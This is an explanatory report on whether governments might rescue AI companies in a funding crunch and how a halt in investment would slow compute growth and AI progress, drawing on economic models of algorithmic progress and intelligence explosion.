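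A similar promise would help Alphabet much more than CoreWeave, because the 2020 programme was mostly for companies that had recently held investment-grade ratings. American law also requires the Federal Reserve to open its emergency lending to a broad group of borrowers, and forbids it to lend to insolvent ones. The Fed could calm a panic in the bond market, but it could not easily rescue a single AI lab.

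The government could instead guarantee loans for data centres or their power plants. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The government could also become a large customer of AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI labs contracts worth up to $200 million each, but a one-gigawatt campus costs about 200 times the maximum value of one of those contracts.

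Public money could therefore keep some important sites going, but replacing private investors would be much harder. The American bank rescue of 2008 started with $700 billion, less than the four hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026 alone.

### The dispute over a backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would let the company borrow more cheaply and put up less of its own money. She withdrew the suggestion within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because other labs would take the place of any that failed. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres.

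But public support can take less obvious forms. Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. The company had also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres. A 35% credit on the full cost of a $41 billion campus would be worth over $14 billion. Nvidia has since provided much of what Friar described by guaranteeing rent in Ohio.

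The argument returned with the sell-off of 2026. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) criticises President Trump's interest in government stakes in AI companies, arguing that such stakes would concentrate power in Washington. The government had already taken a stake of about 10% in Intel, the American chipmaker, in 2025. A stake helps construction only if the government pays with new money, and most of what it paid Intel came from grants it had previously promised.

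Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call a bill on building permits a bailout. Faster permits could help projects like Oracle's in New Mexico, but they would not give a neocloud the money to repay a loan. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to make the government a "liability shield" for AI labs. Bessent was talking about responsibility for harm, so his refusal does not rule out financial help.

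On the left, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, think refusing could win the party a lasting majority. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare for the industry's demands. These campaigners do not speak for the party, but the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Trump would find it much easier to use existing loan programmes and contracts than to get a new rescue fund.

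The main argument for a rescue is rivalry with China. If the Chinese government kept paying for compute during an American slump, Chinese labs could catch up, and Kimi K3 showed they were already close. This argument would be more persuasive if private investors stopped funding even the strongest American labs, which had not happened by December 2026.

The main argument against government rescues is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear the loss. Suppose a loan has a 10% chance of default, and the lender would then lose half its money. The expected loss is 5% of the loan, so the lender has to charge at least that much extra. If the lender thinks there is a 60% chance that the government would cover the loss, its expected loss falls to 2%. Lenders would then finance weaker projects, even before the government had spent anything.

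A rescue can reduce this problem by saving the business without saving its investors. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the American government paid to keep its factories working, but the old shareholders lost everything and bondholders lost most of their money. A bankrupt neocloud could keep its data centres running in the same way. But new construction would still need new investment, and investors who had just lost their money would be unlikely to provide it.

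## What a funding stop would do to computing power and AI progress

When builders run out of money, they stop adding chips, but the chips already in data centres keep working even if they change owners. A funding stop would therefore slow the growth of compute, but probably would not reduce the amount in use during the first few years. The effect on AI progress depends on how much researchers, human or artificial, can achieve with a nearly fixed number of chips.

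### What happens to the stock of chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

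Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li's index also accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data, both of which matter a great deal when an agent is working.

Let this year's chip sales be 1, and ignore the retirement of old chips. If sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year, last year's were 0.4 and those of the year before were 0.16. The stock of installed chips is then

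1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

| Yearly sales from now on | Stock after one year | Stock after two years | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold | 4.17 | 10.4 | 6.25-fold |
| Stay at 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2.2-fold |
| Drop to 0.5 and stay there | 2.17 | 2.67 | 1.6-fold |
| Stop completely | 1.67 | 1.67 | none |

Even if sales halved, there would be 60% more compute in two years than there is now. But with flat sales, the stock of compute would take almost nine years to reach the level it would reach in two if sales kept growing on trend.

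A funding stop is unlikely to end spending on computing power completely, because the richest builders have income of their own. By Epoch AI's projection, the hyperscalers' spending has only recently overtaken their operating cash flow, so they could still spend about as much as before without outside funding if they gave up dividends and share buybacks. Neoclouds and many developers would have to stop. That suggests chip sales would end up somewhere between flat and halved. The effect on computing power might be a little better than that, since a dollar buys more compute each year as chips improve.

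The outlook is worse once retirements are counted. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that compute hardware depreciates by about 30% a year. At that rate, a stock of 1.67 would lose 0.5 a year, which halved sales would only just replace. This probably overstates the losses during a funding stop, because part of the 30% is obsolescence. Owners scrap working chips when better ones arrive, and they would have less reason to do so if few better ones were arriving.

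A short stop can also cause a delay longer than the stop itself. If sales fell to zero for one year, returned to 1 in the next, and then grew 2.5-fold a year again, the stock would pass 10.4 only towards the end of the fourth year, nearly two years later than without the stop.

### A study of slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures ability using the research group METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the compute behind the models also grew exponentially.

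Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

Yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training and E is the compute used for experiments. A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which measures how much each unit of compute achieves. The parameter β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help.

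If compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, A settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both terms inside F then depend on compute. Because time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate for six years, Whitfill and colleagues infer that one is proportional to the other:

Growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of compute

So if compute grows half as fast, time horizon does too. In the example above, the stock of compute would grow 1.6-fold in the first year if sales stayed flat. At that pace, it would take two years to grow about 2.5-fold, instead of the usual one. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every fourteen.

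Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as the press reported them in 2025. In these projections, spending grows on the old trend until about 2028 and then more slowly. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

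One part of the model was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. As the theory predicts, time horizon rose with training compute along nearly the same line for both, although the gains levelled off slightly at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be much longer, and AI would become able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

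The test covers only two families, and it cannot confirm the more important assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, a reassuringly small difference. But they did not add AI researchers, and they state that the model excludes an explosion driven by software alone and applies only until one begins.

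### A sudden freeze

The rule that capability growth is proportional to compute growth is also misleading about a sudden stop, because taken literally it implies that time horizon stops growing on the day compute does. The second equation implies that growth would slow instead, because researchers without new chips can still run experiments on the old ones.

If β is 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed amount of compute raises A by the same absolute amount every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If compute froze today, A would keep rising at today's absolute pace, about 1.27 times its present level each year. After two years it would be 3.5 times as high as now, a gain that normally takes one year, and its percentage growth would keep slowing.

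They also estimate that each doubling of A × C lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. At that rate, the time horizon would still grow about 1.8-fold during a two-year freeze, compared with almost elevenfold under the old trend. These figures are rough because algorithmic progress could plausibly be anywhere from about twofold to 37-fold a year. A β above 1 would also make the freeze more damaging.

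Other measurements show slower but still rapid progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. They warn, however, that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and nobody has observed a leading lab do several years of algorithmic research without that growth.

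### What would soften a stop

Labs could move chips from serving customers to research. A lab that uses 60% of its compute to serve customers and 40% for research and training could move half of the customers' share, which would raise its research compute from 40% to 70% of its total. That increase equals about seven months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. The lab could do this only once or twice, and it would lose the income from the customers it turned away.

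The leading labs could also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI says much AI compute lies outside those labs, and that its likely users include smaller labs, companies that serve open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and recommendations. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's. If total compute stopped growing, a lab could still match six months of growth at that pace by doubling its share.

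Bankruptcies might help AI companies rent more computing power. A failed neocloud's chips would go to new owners at a discount, and rents would probably fall. If rents fell by a quarter, the same budget would rent a third more chips. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts. It could not easily get the lower price on capacity it has already agreed to rent, so it would benefit mainly when it rented more.

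Some labs could keep paying for compute for a while without new investors. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. The $81 billion it raised in November would cover two years of spending at the third-quarter rate, even with no revenue. If spending continued to quadruple each year, the money would last less than a year.

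The existing stock of chips would also remain very large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. In the stock-and-flow example, flat sales would cut two years of production by about three-quarters, from 8.75 to 2. The remaining quarter could still run millions of agents, and probably tens of millions.

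### What would make it worse

AI research needs more compute than the final training runs alone use. In one of their calculations, Whitfill and colleagues assume that a lab uses a tenth of its research and training compute for training and the rest for experiments. A lab whose compute stopped growing would therefore have to choose between training a bigger model and running the experiments that make the next model better.

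AI researchers also compete for the same chips. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*, October 2026). With a fixed number of chips, this growth cannot continue for long without taking chips away from customers or experiments.

The effect on labs' revenue depends on why funding stopped. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If lenders became afraid and stopped lending while customers still wanted more, labs could raise prices and earn more from each chip. The extra income would pay for some construction and might bring the lenders back. If funding stopped because customers had lost interest, prices would fall and labs would have less to spend on training just as investors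 left. They would have plenty of idle chips for research but might struggle to pay the rent on them.

Restarting would be slow even with money available. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and suppliers who had cancelled their expansion would have to begin again. *GATE* represents such difficulties with a cost that rises faster than the amount of compute added. In a simple case of its formula, the cost is

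Cost = x + ½ × a × x²

where x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, and a measures how hard it is to expand quickly. With a at 1, adding an amount equal to the existing stock costs 1.5. Adding twice as much in a single year costs 4, although spreading it over two years at the first rate would cost only 3. *GATE* assumes an even steeper rise than this, so an industry that lost a year could make it up only at great expense.

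### Investment in models of takeoff

Most models of takeoff do not include the possibility that investors refuse to fund computing power. In *GATE*, a single imaginary planner decides how much the whole economy spends on chips, research and everything else to make total consumption over time as valuable as possible. The model has no share prices, interest rates or lenders. The planner never has to refinance a loan and cannot panic.

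*GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much work AI will eventually be able to do. The planner then invests more cautiously and revises the plan as evidence arrives. This is the closest the model comes to representing news about AI progress. But the true path always ends in full automation, so the evidence eventually rules out the pessimistic possibilities. The model would not produce a loss of funding by itself, but a user can imitate one with a tax on hardware or a limit on training runs.

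*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, assumes that the world's AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. In the scenario, investors remain enthusiastic and the American stock market rises by 30% in 2026. The later AI Futures Model, from the same group, uses a forecast of compute growth as an input. A user could add a sudden stop to that forecast, but the model does not connect the stop to markets or to disappointing revenue.

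Cunningham and colleagues come closer to including finance. They describe AI progress as a set of *feedback loops*, such as better algorithms making AI more capable and more capable AI finding better algorithms. In another loop, AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more compute. Each link in a loop has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

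A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one broken link reduces it to zero. In an invented example, the loops inside the labs add up to 0.9 and the loop through the economy adds 0.2, so the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If investors stop turning the extra output into data centres, the total drops to 0.9 and growth gradually slows. But if the loops inside the labs already add up to 1.1, losing the money does not end the acceleration. The effect of a funding stop therefore depends heavily on whether it comes before or after the loops inside the labs total more than 1.

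### Before and after AI does most of the research

As of late 2026, the feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research seem too weak to sustain acceleration without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes researchers about 41% more productive if each point adds 9%, compared with 75% if each point added 15%.

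If this is right, a funding stop now would slow AI progress considerably, much as Whitfill and colleagues predict. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their data are poor and that the effect has been growing, so this conclusion could change within a few years.

Once AI can do the work of human researchers, better software can partly replace new chips. If an algorithm halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, a lab can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Whether this speeds up research depends on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. More thinking can largely replace experiments if σ is above 1, but the shortage of experiments limits progress if σ is below 1.

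Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining the two. If researchers and compute have equal weight,

Research effort = (½ × K^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where K is research compute and L is the amount of research labour. The table starts with both at 1 and freezes K while the number of AI researchers multiplies.

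| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If compute is frozen and σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 0.5, even a thousand times as many researchers would not quite double research effort, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Frozen compute would slow research only slightly if σ were 2.58.

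Even with high substitutability, progress on frozen chips may not explode, because improvements also get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^φ × (research effort)^λ, where φ measures how past progress affects further discoveries and λ measures how much faster the work goes with more effort. Progress on frozen chips explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1 when σ is above 1, but φ alone has to exceed 1 when σ is below 1. If φ did exceed 1, even a fixed team of humans would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

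Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labs can substitute computing power for researchers, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the labs used much more of it per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so a near-frontier experiment needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to about zero.

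So the same data support opposite answers. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute the labs used for research by assuming it was always a third of training compute. If that fraction changed over the years, either estimate could be badly wrong.

In the version with near-frontier experiments, if a funding stop keeps a lab's training runs from growing, its experiments don't need to grow either, so it can run as many each year as before. Using AI systems as researchers would not speed up the search for better algorithms much, but frozen compute would not slow it down. The lab would lose only the gains from bigger training runs. It could also learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, which would let it run more experiments on the same chips. If AI systems proved much better at this than humans, the shortage of compute would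 matter less than the estimate near zero suggests.

Human researchers could become the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that lets a lab run more AI researchers on each chip from progress that lets AI researchers take over tasks only humans could do. Research requires many kinds of task, so extra copies of an AI researcher are of limited use while some tasks still need a person. The paper sets aside limits on compute for training and experiments, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion are not enough to show that one could survive a funding stop.

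If better software can substitute for more computing power, a funding stop would slow AI progress most shortly before AI takes over most research. Labs would already be paying for very expensive training runs and would still need larger ones to reach that point. A year later, the same stop might hardly slow them, as long as they could still pay for electricity and keep their chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI becomes much better at improving AI without becoming much better at other valuable work. Weak sales could then discourage lenders just when a lab no longer needed many new data centres.
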